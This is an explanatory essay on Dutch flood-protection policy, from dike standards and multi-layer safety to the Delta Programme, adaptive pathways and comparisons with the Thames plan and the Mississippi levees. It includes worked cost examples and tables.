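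From 2010 the government worked on a long-term strategy for the rivers, with stricter safety standards and a larger expected flow. Widening the rivers could not meet these requirements on its own, because it would have had to lower the water level too much, so the planners proposed combining stronger dikes with more room. Asselman and Klijn note that this would again cost more than dikes alone, and that the old debate resumed.

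## Did the Netherlands stop relying on prevention?

The Dutch still rely mainly on preventing floods. In January 2026 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat wrote to parliament that prevention is and will remain the main pillar of flood safety policy. Stronger dikes and wider rivers are both forms of prevention, so the old debate was about how to keep the water out.

Other official documents describe a much bigger change. Since 2010 the state, provinces, municipalities and water boards have worked together on the Delta Programme, a national plan for flood safety, fresh water and climate-proof land use. The Delta Commissioner, a government official, leads it. According to Deltaprogramma (2024), the letter that presented the plan for 2025, the Dutch had controlled water excellently for centuries, but getting even better at it would no longer be enough, and they would also have to change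 how they use their land.

If such statements are right, a lasting change in Dutch river policy began in the 1990s, which van Herk, Rijke and colleagues saw as a "paradigm shift". A more sceptical view is that the water managers changed their language more than their institutions.

### New language, same water managers

In 1999 the researcher Van Hemert argued that "room for the river" really meant room for the engineer. She claimed that Rijkswaterstaat had adopted new language so that people would keep seeing its organisation and budget as necessary.

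Wiering and Arts were not sure she was right. They looked for changes in the ideas behind river policy, the rules, the organisations involved, and the division of money and power. They considered the shift deep if all four had changed and shallow if only the ideas had.

Some rules had changed. A new procedure, the water test, required planners to consider flooding, drought and groundwater early in every relevant building plan, and to compensate for any harm to the water system. The government was also preparing a single Water Act, which later replaced several separate laws. But the same organisations remained in charge. The extra money for dikes after 1995 went to the ministry, the provinces and the water boards, while environmental groups and ecologists still had little power.

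Wiering and Arts therefore rejected Van Hemert's claim, but placed the change in a "grey zone" between shallow and deep. They also found the new ideas ambiguous. Some plans for making room still included higher dikes, and most water engineers still put safety above landscape and nature.

The study's conclusion is about who makes the decisions, not how much the country relies on prevention. Established water managers could have funded evacuation plans, and newcomers could have asked for more dikes. The study also appeared before most of the digging began. The laws and budgets of the following twenty years are better evidence.

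### Three layers with unequal weight

In 2009 the government adopted multi-layer safety, which combines three kinds of measures. The first layer is preventing floods. The second is planning land use to limit damage, for example by keeping hospitals and power stations out of the lowest places. The third is managing the emergency with warnings, evacuation and shelter. The second and third layers are forms of resilience, so official policy no longer relied on prevention alone.

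The law sets a numerical standard that every main flood defence must meet by 2050, but it sets none for land-use planning. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbrief Water t.b.v. het Commissiedebat Water op 25 juni 2026* (2026) explains that water and soil should guide decisions about where to build, but are not enough on their own to rule out a development. Authorities must weigh them against other interests, so they can still approve houses in a deep polder if they think the need for homes is more important.

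The building ban of 4 December 2026 is stricter, but it restricts land use for the sake of prevention.

One reason for the imbalance is that good prevention makes resilience less worthwhile. Suppose a flood would cause €1 billion of damage, and flood-proof construction would halve that. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 a year, flood-proof construction saves an average of €5 million a year. If dikes have already reduced the chance to 1 in 10,000, it saves only €50,000 a year. Very few measures that affect thousands of buildings cost so little.

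The imbalance also reinforces itself. In *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, Kind, a researcher at the institute Deltares, compared the costs and benefits of stricter standards but left out measures that limit damage. He explained that the Dutch had little experience with such measures and lacked the institutions for them, because they had always concentrated on collective prevention. He counted only dike strengthening, generally the cheapest structural way to reduce flood risk in the Netherlands. His study could therefore show how much prevention was worth paying for, but not whether resilience would have been better value in some places.

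### Ten times safer everywhere, or only in three regions

The study followed a 2008 proposal for much more prevention. A second Delta Committee had advised the government to make the standards of all dike rings at least ten times stricter, partly because the population and wealth behind the dikes had grown greatly since the 1960s. The committee had not compared the costs with the benefits. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, put the cost of the dike works needed to meet the stricter standards at €11.5 billion.

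Kind used an extended version of Eijgenraam's model, which could treat separate stretches of the same dike ring differently. The discount rate was 5.5% a year. To estimate the damage, researchers ran more than 600 simulations of where floodwater would go and how deep it would be.

Kind also put a price on lives, which van Dantzig had been reluctant to do. Researchers had asked a large number of households to choose between different levels of safety and cost. Economists use such choices to calculate the value of a statistical life. If people will pay €9 a year to cut their chance of drowning from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the value is €9 divided by the difference between those two chances, or €1 million. The Dutch answers gave about €7 million. Kind added €100,000 for each serious injury and €2,500 for each person who had to evacuate. Losses without a market price made up about 30%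 of all damage on average, so including them raised the total by a little over 40%, whereas van Dantzig had doubled it.

The use of averages, which Van Dantzig had doubts about, remained a weakness. Most households would pay more than their average loss to avoid losing everything, which makes stricter standards worthwhile. Kind added only 8% to the material damage to account for this, because he assumed that the government would compensate 75% of the losses. If it compensated half, the addition would be 41%. Dutch law does not oblige the government to compensate any fixed share, so Kind urged it to accept responsibility for compensating losses if it used his results.

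Three areas show how the optimum depends on both damage and cost:

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 (billion euros) | Cost of making a flood ten times rarer (million euros) | Damage divided by cost | Optimal flood probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Central Holland near Rotterdam | 75.1 | 348 | 216 | 1/13,700 |
| Betuwe, along the Waal | 70.8 | 850 | 83 | 1/2,700 |
| Zutphen, on the IJssel | 6.6 | 35 | 189 | 1/8,700 |

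Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose as the Betuwe, but its dikes are so cheap to improve that it should get much better protection. As a rule of thumb, dividing the potential damage by the cost of improving the dikes, then multiplying by 38, gives the denominator of the protection standard. For the Betuwe this gives about 1/3,150, close to the model's result.

Kind found that flood protection standards along the Rhine and the Meuse seemed too low, while many on the coast were relatively high. The old law had given the river areas the weakest protection, even though a breach could leave water four or five metres deep in the river polders. Most sea floods would be shallower and cover less land.

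The exact figures are quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how much damage a flood would do in 2050. An estimated optimum of 1/2,000 a year could reasonably lie anywhere between 1/1,000 and 1/5,000. The finding that rivers need more protection is more reliable, because it held when Kind varied the assumptions.

Eijgenraam and colleagues concluded that the government should raise the standards in only three regions. This would save about €7.8 billion compared with the committee's proposal. The remaining investment of about €3.7 billion would provide two-thirds of the benefits for about a third of the cost. In 2012 the responsible state secretary accepted the results as a basis for new legislation. The saving came from dropping prevention that was not worth its cost, without needing evacuation plans or flood-proof houses to replace it.

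### The standards since 2017

The standards that came into force in 2017 set a maximum flood probability for each section of dike. The law covers 237 main defences. Of these, 22 stand in front of other defences and have a standard for their own failure. One is the Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea.

By 2050, nobody behind the dikes should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. That chance is the product of three numbers:

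yearly chance of death = flood probability × share of people who do not leave in time × chance that the flood kills someone who is still there

The law therefore allows a higher flood probability where more people can get away. If a flood would kill 1 in 100 of the people still in the area, the limits would be:

| People who leave in time | Highest acceptable flood probability per year |
|---|---|
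| None | 1/1,000 |
| Half | 1/500 |
| 90% | 1/100 |

A section gets a stricter standard if a flood there would do great economic damage, kill many people at once or disable infrastructure of national importance.

Under this formula, a better chance of evacuation can lower the legal standard for a dike. The ministry reviewed the standards and found reason to consider changing them for 36 sections. Earlier calculations had been too cautious about evacuation, especially on the Wadden Islands off the north coast, and newer simulations predicted fewer deaths in some areas. The minister now plans to relax the standard for Schiermonnikoog from 1/1,000 to 1/100 a year, and for one section on Terschelling from 1/3,000 to 1/100. According to safety plans, the islands have enough places to shelter. The change would make most of the planned dike strengthening on Schiermonnikoog unnecessary.

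On these islands, resilience would replace some prevention. People's chance of dying in a flood should stay within the limit, but the law would allow floods on Schiermonnikoog to be ten times as likely as it allows now. Regional politicians asked for an exception, but the minister refused because money spent on unnecessarily strict standards would not be available for dikes that urgently need work. The water boards accepted the method but wanted investment in the other layers too, since any dike can fail.

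But the islands are a small part of the country, and the review found no reason to change the standard for the great majority of dike sections.

### Limburg in July 2021

Flood defences on the main rivers give little protection from heavy rain over the hills. In July 2021 the main dikes along the Meuse held, but smaller rivers in southern Limburg overflowed, and the Geul flooded the town of Valkenburg. The same weather killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium, but nobody drowned in the Netherlands.

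The government then set up a policy group, the Beleidstafel wateroverlast en hoogwater, which expanded multi-layer safety to five layers. The two new layers are making residents and businesses aware of the risk and rebuilding damaged areas so that they cope better next time. The group was still following up 21 recommendations and 80 actions across the five layers in its fifth progress report (Beleidstafel wateroverlast en hoogwater, 2026). The country is giving resilience much more attention than it did before.

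It applies mainly to floods that threaten lives, though. The ministry distinguishes these from *wateroverlast*, or water nuisance, which can do considerable damage but is very unlikely to kill anyone. It gives land-use planning and emergency management a larger role in dealing with water nuisance, for which other authorities are responsible. The minister is also considering whether some dikes in the Limburg part of the Meuse valley should still count as main defences, because a flood there would pose no real danger to life.

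The distinction makes sense for a flooded cellar but is less convincing for a fast-rising stream in a narrow valley. The progress report mentions an investigation which found that extreme rain can also endanger people, and that the authorities cannot rule this out. If so, some of the places where the Dutch rely most on resilience are places where flooding could do serious harm.

### More dikes to strengthen, and not enough money

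The dike programme is the clearest sign of how much the country still depends on prevention. In 2014 the government estimated that about 1,500 kilometres of dikes and other defences needed strengthening by 2050. By November 2023 the estimate had grown to about 2,000 kilometres, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses*. By then engineers had better ways of measuring the dikes and more information about the future climate. The government had set aside €12.6 billion, but now expected to need €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion. Deltaprogramma was more cautious, saying that the increase was possibly 500 kilometres and that the costs were still very uncertain.

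The caution was justified, because the estimate has since come down. In January 2026 the ministry put the total at 1,400 kilometres. That length was recently estimated to cost €14 billion to €23 billion, still more than was set aside in 2023.

Only 230 of the 1,400 kilometres met the standard in January 2026. The state and the water boards had by then worked together on the programme for ten years, finishing about 23 kilometres a year. They now have to finish almost 50 a year to meet the deadline. Many projects spent the early years in preparation, so the slow start is less alarming than it looks. But costs are rising faster than inflation, and the ministry admits that projects sometimes miss their milestones.

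The dikes also compete with other water projects for money. According to the Delta Programme, it needs €30.8 billion until 2050, but the national Delta Fund should have €27.4 billion available for it. Pumps, locks and barriers from the last century are also wearing out.

The bill grew partly because building costs rose and partly because the dikes had weaknesses that earlier estimates had missed, so the increase alone does not prove that the Dutch prefer dikes to resilience. The government's response is stronger evidence. It kept the 2050 deadline, looked for ways to build faster, and proposed weaker standards only where people would still have the promised protection from drowning. It did not propose leaving the dikes as they were and spending the money on evacuation or flood-proof houses.

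### The Delta Programme 2027

The newest plan, published in September 2026, is called *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar*, roughly "from engineering control to resilience". *Maakbaar* describes something people can shape as they wish. Deltaprogramma (2026) presents changing with the climate as the only option. Under the plan, the Dutch should invest more in water management, adapt land use from now on, and know what to do in extreme weather.

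Its flood safety measures are mostly familiar. The authorities will continue to strengthen dikes throughout the country and reserve space along all the large rivers, lakes and coasts for later work. They will also keep adding sand to the coast and prepare for the storm surge barriers to reach the end of their working lives in the second half of the century. The goal is still basic protection for everyone behind the dikes by 2050.

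The plans for land use are less advanced. The authorities still have to set concrete goals for climate adaptation and find lasting funding. The national government is to ensure that vital services can withstand floods and extreme weather by 2050, and local authorities will continue to test how vulnerable their areas are. If the country pursues these plans seriously, resilience will matter more, but it starts far behind dikes, which already have legal standards and a building programme.

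The plan follows a review that the authorities carry out every six years. In its summary of that review, Deltaprogramma (2026) describes a fundamental change of course, from fighting against water to living with it. A public campaign used similar language around the turn of the century. According to the summary, the Dutch will adapt while continuing to fight high water, so living with water is an addition to prevention.

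The Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the review on 7 September 2026 after a summer of severe drought. He called for water spending to rise from about 1% of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), which took the figures from the broadcaster NOS. He said that even then the country could not prevent all damage from climate change.

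These amounts cover fresh water and climate-proofing as well as flood defences. Even at €23 billion, the dike programme would cost only about €1 billion a year until 2050. The total could therefore double without doubling the spending on dikes, and the extra money could pay for a good deal of resilience.

Much of the extra money would still go to engineering. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), the Commissioner's announcement, includes billions of euros for large new pumps at IJmuiden, on the coast near Amsterdam, and later on the Afsluitdijk. The pumps are needed because river water will no longer flow out easily by itself as the sea rises. Verdaas also wants the country to start preparing new Delta Works, including a replacement for the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, the last major structure of the original Delta Works.

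He insisted that technology alone would not be enough. *Het is niet meer vanzelfsprekend om in ons moeras te leven* (2026), from the farming news service Nieuwe Oogst, reports that he considers technical measures almost exhausted. This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with his own list of pumps and barriers. It fits farmers' problems better, because no pump can supply enough fresh water everywhere in a dry summer or keep salt out of every field near the coast.

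Most of the damage Verdaas asks people to accept is of this kind. Some farmland will become too salty for its current crops, some fields will stay under water after heavy rain, and more cellars will flood. To protect against the large floods that could kill thousands, he wants wider rivers, new barriers and a coast built up with sand and silt.

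## How do you plan for a danger that will grow by an unknown amount?

The right size for a new storm surge barrier depends on how far the sea will rise during its working life. Van Dantzig dealt with such unknowns by assuming the worst he considered realistic. He estimated that the land was sinking by about 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea, but used one metre in his pessimistic calculation. The actual rate over the next fifty years was much lower.

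The range is much wider now. Dutch researchers work with scenarios of 0.5 to 2 metres of sea level rise by 2100, and 1 to more than 5 metres by 2200. The Met Office and the University of Bristol expect 0.4 to 0.6 metres for Britain by 2100, but their worst case for 2300 is over 15 metres, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026).

Eijgenraam showed that for ordinary dikes a wrong forecast adds only a few percent to the cost, because the next round of work can be done earlier or later than planned. A barrier, a new lake level or a housing estate on land that may be needed for floodwater is much harder to correct.

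The Dutch handle such choices through adaptive delta management. Officials make only the decisions that cannot wait, keep the other options open, and agree in advance which developments will prompt the next step. Zevenbergen, Rijke and colleagues (2015), in *Room for the River*, write that the Delta Programme took the idea from a plan for London and the Thames and used it to try to avoid both overspending and underinvestment. The Room for the River programme had already applied the idea on a small scale when builders lowered about 500 groynes along the Waal in three rounds and changed the design after the first.

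The Delta Programme reports to parliament every September and reviews its main decisions every six years. For each review, officials sort choices into those they must make now, those that can wait until the next review, and those that can wait longer. Every year, a Signal Group with members from the weather institute, Rijkswaterstaat and several research bodies advises the Delta Commissioner on new developments that might matter.

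### How to draw an adaptation pathway

An adaptation pathway is a planned sequence of measures in which the timing of each switch depends on observed conditions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) explains how to construct one. Planners first define success in measurable terms, such as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. They then check where the current policy, if left unchanged, would miss these targets across a range of possible futures, and list measures that could close the gap.

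The next step is to find each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting the objectives. For example, a sluice that drains a lake by gravity fails once the sea outside is too high, whenever that happens. Planners then use scenarios to estimate the date when those conditions would occur, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the measure's sell-by date. The estimate only has to be roughly right, such as fifty years from now, give or take ten.

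Planners have to replace a measure when it reaches its tipping point, so they link measures into sequences and draw them like a metro map, with stations where they can change lines. In one example map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four available measures would then work for the rest of the century. The third would last only about five years before planners had to change again, and the fourth would last the century unless one particular scenario occurred. The map contains nine routes, and a scorecard compares their costs and side effects.

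From these the planners choose two to four routes that suit people with different priorities. They look for ways to keep those routes open, such as reserving land. They also choose signposts, which are the developments to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which to act. They start the first measures immediately and hold the rest until a trigger is reached.

Van Dantzig also planned a sequence, but he fixed the interval between dike raisings in advance, using the rates he had assumed. *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies*, a 2017 simulation of coastal defence, compared plans optimised in advance with rules that respond to observed conditions, when both sea-level rise and storm surges are uncertain. The rules did at least as well as the plans on every objective, and better on some. However, the simulation assumed that governments would always follow the rules.

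### When Lake IJssel can no longer drain by itself

Haasnoot and colleagues tried their method on the IJsselmeer, a lake behind a 33-kilometre dam called the Afsluitdijk. The river IJssel flows into the lake, and sluices in the dam let the surplus out when the sea is low enough. As the sea rises, the sluices will be able to drain the lake less often. Using expert judgement and early model results, they estimated that the existing arrangements would last about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten. After that, the lake could rise with the sea and keep draining by gravity, or pumps could hold it at its present level.

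Bos and Zwaneveld report that the lake would become difficult to control in a pessimistic scenario in which the sea rises by 25 centimetres by 2035. If 25 centimetres is the tipping point, the date when the sea reaches it depends on the scenario. In the slowest scenario the Dutch used at the time, the sea rises by 15 centimetres by 2050 and 35 by 2100, so it would reach 25 around 2075, forty years later than in the pessimistic one.

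The government has to act before the tipping point, because pumps take time to build:

trigger = tipping point − (yearly rise × years needed to prepare)

Suppose planning and building the pumps takes ten years. In the fast scenario the sea rises by about 0.6 centimetres a year, so the trigger is 25 − 6 = 19 centimetres. In the slow scenario it rises by 0.4 centimetres a year by then, so the trigger is 21. A trigger of 19 centimetres leaves at least ten years in both, so planners don't have to know beforehand which scenario is right. The sea would reach it around 2025 in the fast scenario and around 2060 in the slow one.

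The planners also had to choose between the two measures. In 2008 the second Delta Committee had advised letting the lake rise with the sea, by 1.5 metres in a pessimistic scenario. Pumps had a reputation for being too expensive, partly because of the energy they use. But a higher lake needs higher dikes all the way around it. In 2012 the CPB compared the costs for the more extreme of two climate scenarios:

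| Present value, million euros | Pumps, lake stays level | Lake rises with the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in safety | 1,094 | 1,882 |
| Remaining flood damage | 971 | 1,256 |
| Other costs | 4 | 132 |
| Total | 2,069 | 3,270 |

Pumps were €1.2 billion cheaper than a higher lake. The higher lake would have held 1,000 million cubic metres of fresh water for dry summers instead of 600 million, but other measures could add the same reserve to the pumping plan for €55 million. The government chose pumps in 2015.

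Pumps also suit an uncertain future better. If the sea rises slowly, the government can install some of them later, but it would have to finish the dikes around the lake before letting the lake rise. A 2014 study suggested that pumps would also considerably change the best safety standards for those dikes, but the government did not take this into account in its proposed standards.

The Afsluitdijk needed renovation to meet its legal standard of 1/10,000 a year. CPB's *A cost-effectiveness analysis to prepare the "Afsluitdijk" for the future* (2011) examined six designs. Bos and Zwaneveld consider one of them the most flexible because it began by renovating the existing dam and left new structures for later. CPB calculated that working in stages would cost several hundred million euros less than strengthening the dam all at once, and would still be safe enough.

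The six designs did not differ dramatically in flexibility, since engineers could adapt any of them to a faster rise at limited extra cost. The CPB advised the government to combine the best parts of the designs instead of picking one. A "green" version of the dam, for example, would have cost an extra €700 million, while a sluice for fish offered similar benefits for nature for €10 million.

### London moves its deadlines forward

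Thames Estuary 2100 is the London plan that inspired the Dutch. Work on it began in 2003, and the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first version in 2012. The Thames Barrier protects the city by closing when a high tide threatens to flood it. The plan sets out several ways to replace or adapt the barrier but does not yet choose one. Until 2035 the authorities mainly maintain the existing defences, monitor the estuary and reserve land for later works, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*.

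The agency checked its assumptions in 2021. The sea was rising faster than it had a few decades earlier, and the defences were wearing out faster because of climate change, as the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports. But the original plan had already allowed for such a rise, so the date for replacing the barrier stayed the same. The problem was that the barrier had to close more often. Higher walls upstream would let it stay open on more tides. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* give the old and new deadlines:

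| Step | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will follow the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The Environment Agency released a summary of its next check, the 15-year monitoring review, on 6 August 2026, according to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month the Financial Times reported that Britain will have to build a new barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026).

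If the barrier is needed by 2050 instead of 2070, a decision in 2040 would leave ten years to design and build it instead of the thirty the plan allows. The agency would have to choose almost at once. The monitoring seems to have worked in that it revealed problems decades ahead, but much of the time it was supposed to provide may already be gone.

### Protect, advance or retreat

In the Netherlands, the Signal Group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in 2019 the minister responded with a research programme. The researchers worked out four long-term strategies. Two protect the present coastline. One of these keeps the rivers open to the sea, with barriers that can close, and the other shuts them off permanently with locks and pumps. The third strategy is to advance by building new defences out in the sea. The fourth is to accommodate the water by adapting buildings and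 farming and, in its strongest form, moving people to higher ground.

*Economic Implications for Accommodate, Retreat, Protect and More* (Kolen, 2025) estimates the costs of protection and retreat, but not of advance. The test area is the northern part of North Holland, which has 400,000 homes and 185 kilometres of flood defences. Under protection, the authorities strengthen the dikes whenever sea-level rise has used up their margin. Under retreat, the government buys out 4,000 homes a year for a century from 2075, at 125% of their market value. The table gives total costs until 2175, including flood damage, in present value at a discount rate of 2.25%. Sea-level rise is relative to 1995.

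| Scenario | Rise by 2100 | Next dike strengthening | Protection (billion euros) | Retreat behind maintained dikes (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 m | 2100 | 4.1 | 152 |
| Moderate | 0.75 m | 2075 | 4.8 | 153 |
| Extreme | 1 m | 2067 | 5.8 | 154 |
| Very extreme | 2 m | 2055 | 8.3 | 156 |

Retreat costs 19 to 37 times as much as protection, only partly because of the generous price for the homes. If the government paid just the cost of rebuilding them elsewhere, the buyouts would still cost about €106 billion, more than twelve times the cost of protection in the worst scenario.

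Retreat would still require spending on dikes, because people need protection during the hundred years it takes to move them. Without further dike works, retreat would cost €149 billion in the mild scenario and €249 billion in the extreme one. In the very extreme scenario, the modelled cost is about €300 trillion. That total includes rebuilding the area after every flood, even once it floods several times a year, so it mainly shows that such a retreat would collapse long before it was complete.

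Kolen also looked at flood-proofing buildings behind strong dikes. Halving the damage from a flood would save €0.4 billion to €0.7 billion over the whole period, or about €1,000 to €1,750 per home. That is probably too little to pay for protecting a house against two metres of water.

These results support the government's reliance on prevention, but they probably understate the cost of protection somewhat. Kolen, who works for the water consultancy HKV, counted the cost of dikes but not of pumps, barriers or fresh water. The model also uses the same cost for each extra centimetre of dike and does not test whether engineers would have to stop raising dikes at some height. Kolen found no evidence of such a limit in these scenarios and regards retreat as a last resort. Retreat could compare better with protection in less built-up areas.

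### What if the signal comes too late?

Waiting for a signal works well for pumps that take ten years to build, but the Delta Works took more than four times as long. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years to build and planners expect the sea to rise by 0.6 centimetres a year. They would set the trigger 18 centimetres below the tipping point. In Kolen's very extreme scenario, the sea rises by an average of 3 centimetres a year between 2050 and 2100. At that rate, it would reach the tipping point six years after the trigger, and the existing barrier would be inadequate for the 24 years until the new one was finished.

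Planners can avoid this by setting the trigger for the fastest rise they consider plausible. At 3 centimetres a year, the trigger would have to be 90 centimetres below the tipping point, which for many structures means starting now. Planners would then be assuming the worst, as in van Dantzig's method, and would lose most of the benefit of waiting. Adaptive planning is therefore most useful for measures that are quick to carry out or easy to extend. For slow measures, planners can only shorten the delay, for instance by finishing the designs and reserving the site before they know whether the country will need them.

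Some signals are also hard to read. The sea rises fairly steadily, but a river's highest flow varies so much from year to year that a change in the climate may not show up in time to inform the decision, as Zevenbergen and colleagues point out. The two floods of the 1990s that raised the official estimate for the Rhine did not prove that the river had changed.

Keeping options open costs money too. Building bans like the one of December 2026 are meant to prevent towns from building on land later needed for the river, which would make the eventual works more expensive. But a ban imposes costs on landowners and people looking for a home from the first day. At the three sites where the government is lifting its restrictions, people gave up years of building for an option nobody used. The restrictions could still have been worthwhile, just as insurance can be in a year without a fire, but someone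 should compare their costs with the expected benefits. Economists have a method for this, real options analysis, but Bos and Zwaneveld write that Dutch water managers hardly ever use it. Zevenbergen and colleagues found that nobody had calculated what the future options kept open by Room for the River were worth.

The hardest objection to answer is political. A government unwilling to spend money can call its inaction flexibility, and a trigger does not force a later cabinet to act. Zevenbergen and colleagues list earlier attempts at adaptive management that failed because institutions obstructed them, long-term funding for monitoring was lacking, or leaders were unwilling to admit uncertainty. They add that there is still little evidence of success.

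Fixed review dates and named deadlines help because they make delays visible. Reviews of the Thames plan have so far moved decisions to earlier dates. The Dutch review of 2026, which called for a change of course, also produced an agenda for preparing large decisions that the country cannot or need not take yet, including how to respond to extreme sea-level rise. Deltaprogramma lists a separate agenda to ensure that the national government, provinces, municipalities and water boards carry out what they have agreed.

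It will take decades to find out whether this is enough, and even then the answer may be unclear. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an older warning that following a single plan cannot prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it. That comparison isn't possible at Lake IJssel, because there is only one lake and it is getting pumps.

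## What happened in other countries that relied on levees?

In 1927, levees along the lower Mississippi failed on a scale that no modern Dutch river flood has matched. French settlers had built the first levee there, less than a metre high, in 1717 to protect New Orleans. By 1858 levees lined most of the river's lower course, and landowners had paid for much of the work.

### Levees only

Congress created the Mississippi River Commission in 1879. After a flood in 1882, the commission set out to join the separate levees into one continuous line. According to *MRT Levees*, a history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal flood works, the law did not yet allow federal spending just to protect property. The commission therefore justified levees as a help to shipping, arguing that a river confined between them would flush the sandbars out of its bed.

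People had suggested other measures, including reservoirs and floodways, which are areas of low land that take part of the river's water during a flood. The commission rejected them in favour of a policy called "levees only", as the Corps page *Mississippi River Flood Control* recounts. Engineers built the levees to withstand the highest flood on record, much as the Dutch did before the Delta Commission introduced standards based on probability after the 1953 flood. As the levees closed off the land where the river used to spread out, the water between them rose higher, so they had to grow too. A typical levee near Greenville, Mississippi, changed like this:

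| Levee near Greenville | Height | Earth per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | 2.4 m | 15,000 m³ |
| Standard of 1914 | 6.7 m | 200,000 m³ |
| Today | 9.1 m | 430,000 m³ |

From 1882 to 1914 the height less than tripled, but the amount of earth grew thirteenfold, because the levees also became much wider.

The Mississippi levee system was nearly complete by the end of 1926. Months of rain then sent three waves of high water down the river. The federal levees had 17 major breaches, and the flood covered nearly 60,000 square kilometres, almost one and a half times the area of the Netherlands. About 500 people died, according to *Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 Shifted Responsibility to Feds* in the engineering magazine ENR, and tens of thousands of Black residents moved to northern and midwestern cities instead of returning to sharecropping. Another ENR article puts the number of people forced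 from their homes at 630,000.

Critics soon blamed the policy itself. The New Republic's *Can Floods Be Prevented* pointed out that the authorities had raised the levees after every bad flood, about once every six years, and that the next flood had nearly always broken through or gone over them.

### Flooding farmland to spare cities

During the 1927 flood, the authorities dynamited a levee at Caernarvon, downstream of New Orleans, to lower the river at the city. The water flooded two rural parishes, whose residents received little of the promised compensation.

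The Flood Control Act of 1928 turned this kind of emergency measure into a planned one. Levees remained the main defence, and the Corps made them higher and stronger. But it also added floodways, reservoirs and channel improvements, and designed the system for a hypothetical extreme flood instead of the last record flood. Jenkins and Gray (2025) treat the act as the end of the levees-only policy.

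The Corps uses the floodways when the river nears the limit of what the levees can hold. It has opened the Bonnet Carré Spillway, upstream of New Orleans, more than a dozen times since 1937 to let river water into Lake Pontchartrain. In May 2011 it blew up a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, to lower the river at the small city of Cairo, Illinois. The water covered about 530 square kilometres of farmland and about 90 homes.

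The government had bought the right to flood that land decades earlier, but Missouri still went to court to stop the explosion. *Corps doesn't fare well in headlines*, a column in Mississippi's Greenwood Commonwealth, says it is natural for people who live in floodways to feel aggrieved. The people of Brabant had the same grievance about the Beerse Overlaat, although they had never sold anyone the right to flood their land.

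The act also changed who paid for levees. Landowners and local authorities had spent more than $290 million on flood protection in the valley by 1927. From 1928 the federal government paid to build the main levees, while local districts provided the land and maintained the finished work. Saikku describes this as the last step in shifting the burden from private landowners to the nation in *The Federal Government and Flood Control in the Lower Mississippi Valley*. People who wanted to build behind a levee therefore no longer paid most of its cost.

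### Gilbert White's alternatives

In 1936 Congress extended federal flood control to the whole country. Gilbert White, a young geographer then working for the Roosevelt administration, thought the government was considering too few options. He finished his dissertation in 1942, and it was published in 1945. Its best-known sentence, quoted by the Natural Hazards Center, is "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man."

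American policy relied on engineering works, forecasts and relief for victims. White, in *Human adjustment to floods*, examined eight ways of dealing with a flood:

- raising the land
- slowing the flow of rain into rivers by changing how people use the land upstream
- levees, reservoirs and other protective works
- emergency measures, such as moving people and goods
- buildings and bridges that can withstand water
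- different uses for land that floods
- public relief
- insurance

White did not want everyone to leave the floodplains. He listed their advantages, including level land, good soil and easy routes for roads and railways, and wanted people to compare these with the flood losses. Levees would be worth building in some places, while in others it would be cheaper to move a warehouse or grow a different crop. The Dutch would now place most of his eight measures in the second and third layers of safety.

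White later led a team that checked how well the national programme was working. According to Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks two reports*, the team found that the country had spent $4 billion over 21 years on reducing the danger, yet average yearly flood losses were still rising about as fast as before. This supported White's concern but did not prove that the works had failed, because the country had also become richer and more populous, and losses might have risen even faster without the dams and levees.

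### How a levee can increase the expected loss

The levee effect is the tendency of flood protection to make floods rarer but more damaging. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways this happens. More people and valuable buildings move in behind the levee, and residents who feel safe prepare less.

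Suppose a floodplain has 1,000 houses and a 1 in 20 chance of flooding each year, and a flood does $100,000 of damage to each house. A levee cuts the chance to 1 in 100. Builders who had avoided the land now consider it safe, and after thirty years it has 6,000 houses. When the river breaks through the levee, the water is deeper than in the old floods and nobody has moved their belongings upstairs, so the damage is $150,000 per house.

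| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Houses | Loss in one flood | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levee | 1/20 | 1,000 | $100 million | $5 million |
| Levee just built | 1/100 | 1,000 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Thirty years later | 1/100 | 6,000 | $900 million | $9 million |
| Thirty years later, if nobody had built the levee | 1/20 | 2,000 | $200 million | $10 million |

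A flood is one-fifth as likely as before the levee, but each flood does nine times as much damage, so the average loss has almost doubled.

The last row matters because towns also grow without levees. If this town would have reached 2,000 houses anyway, the levee still reduces the average loss slightly and lets 4,000 more households live by the river. The levee may have been a good investment if living there is worth enough to them.

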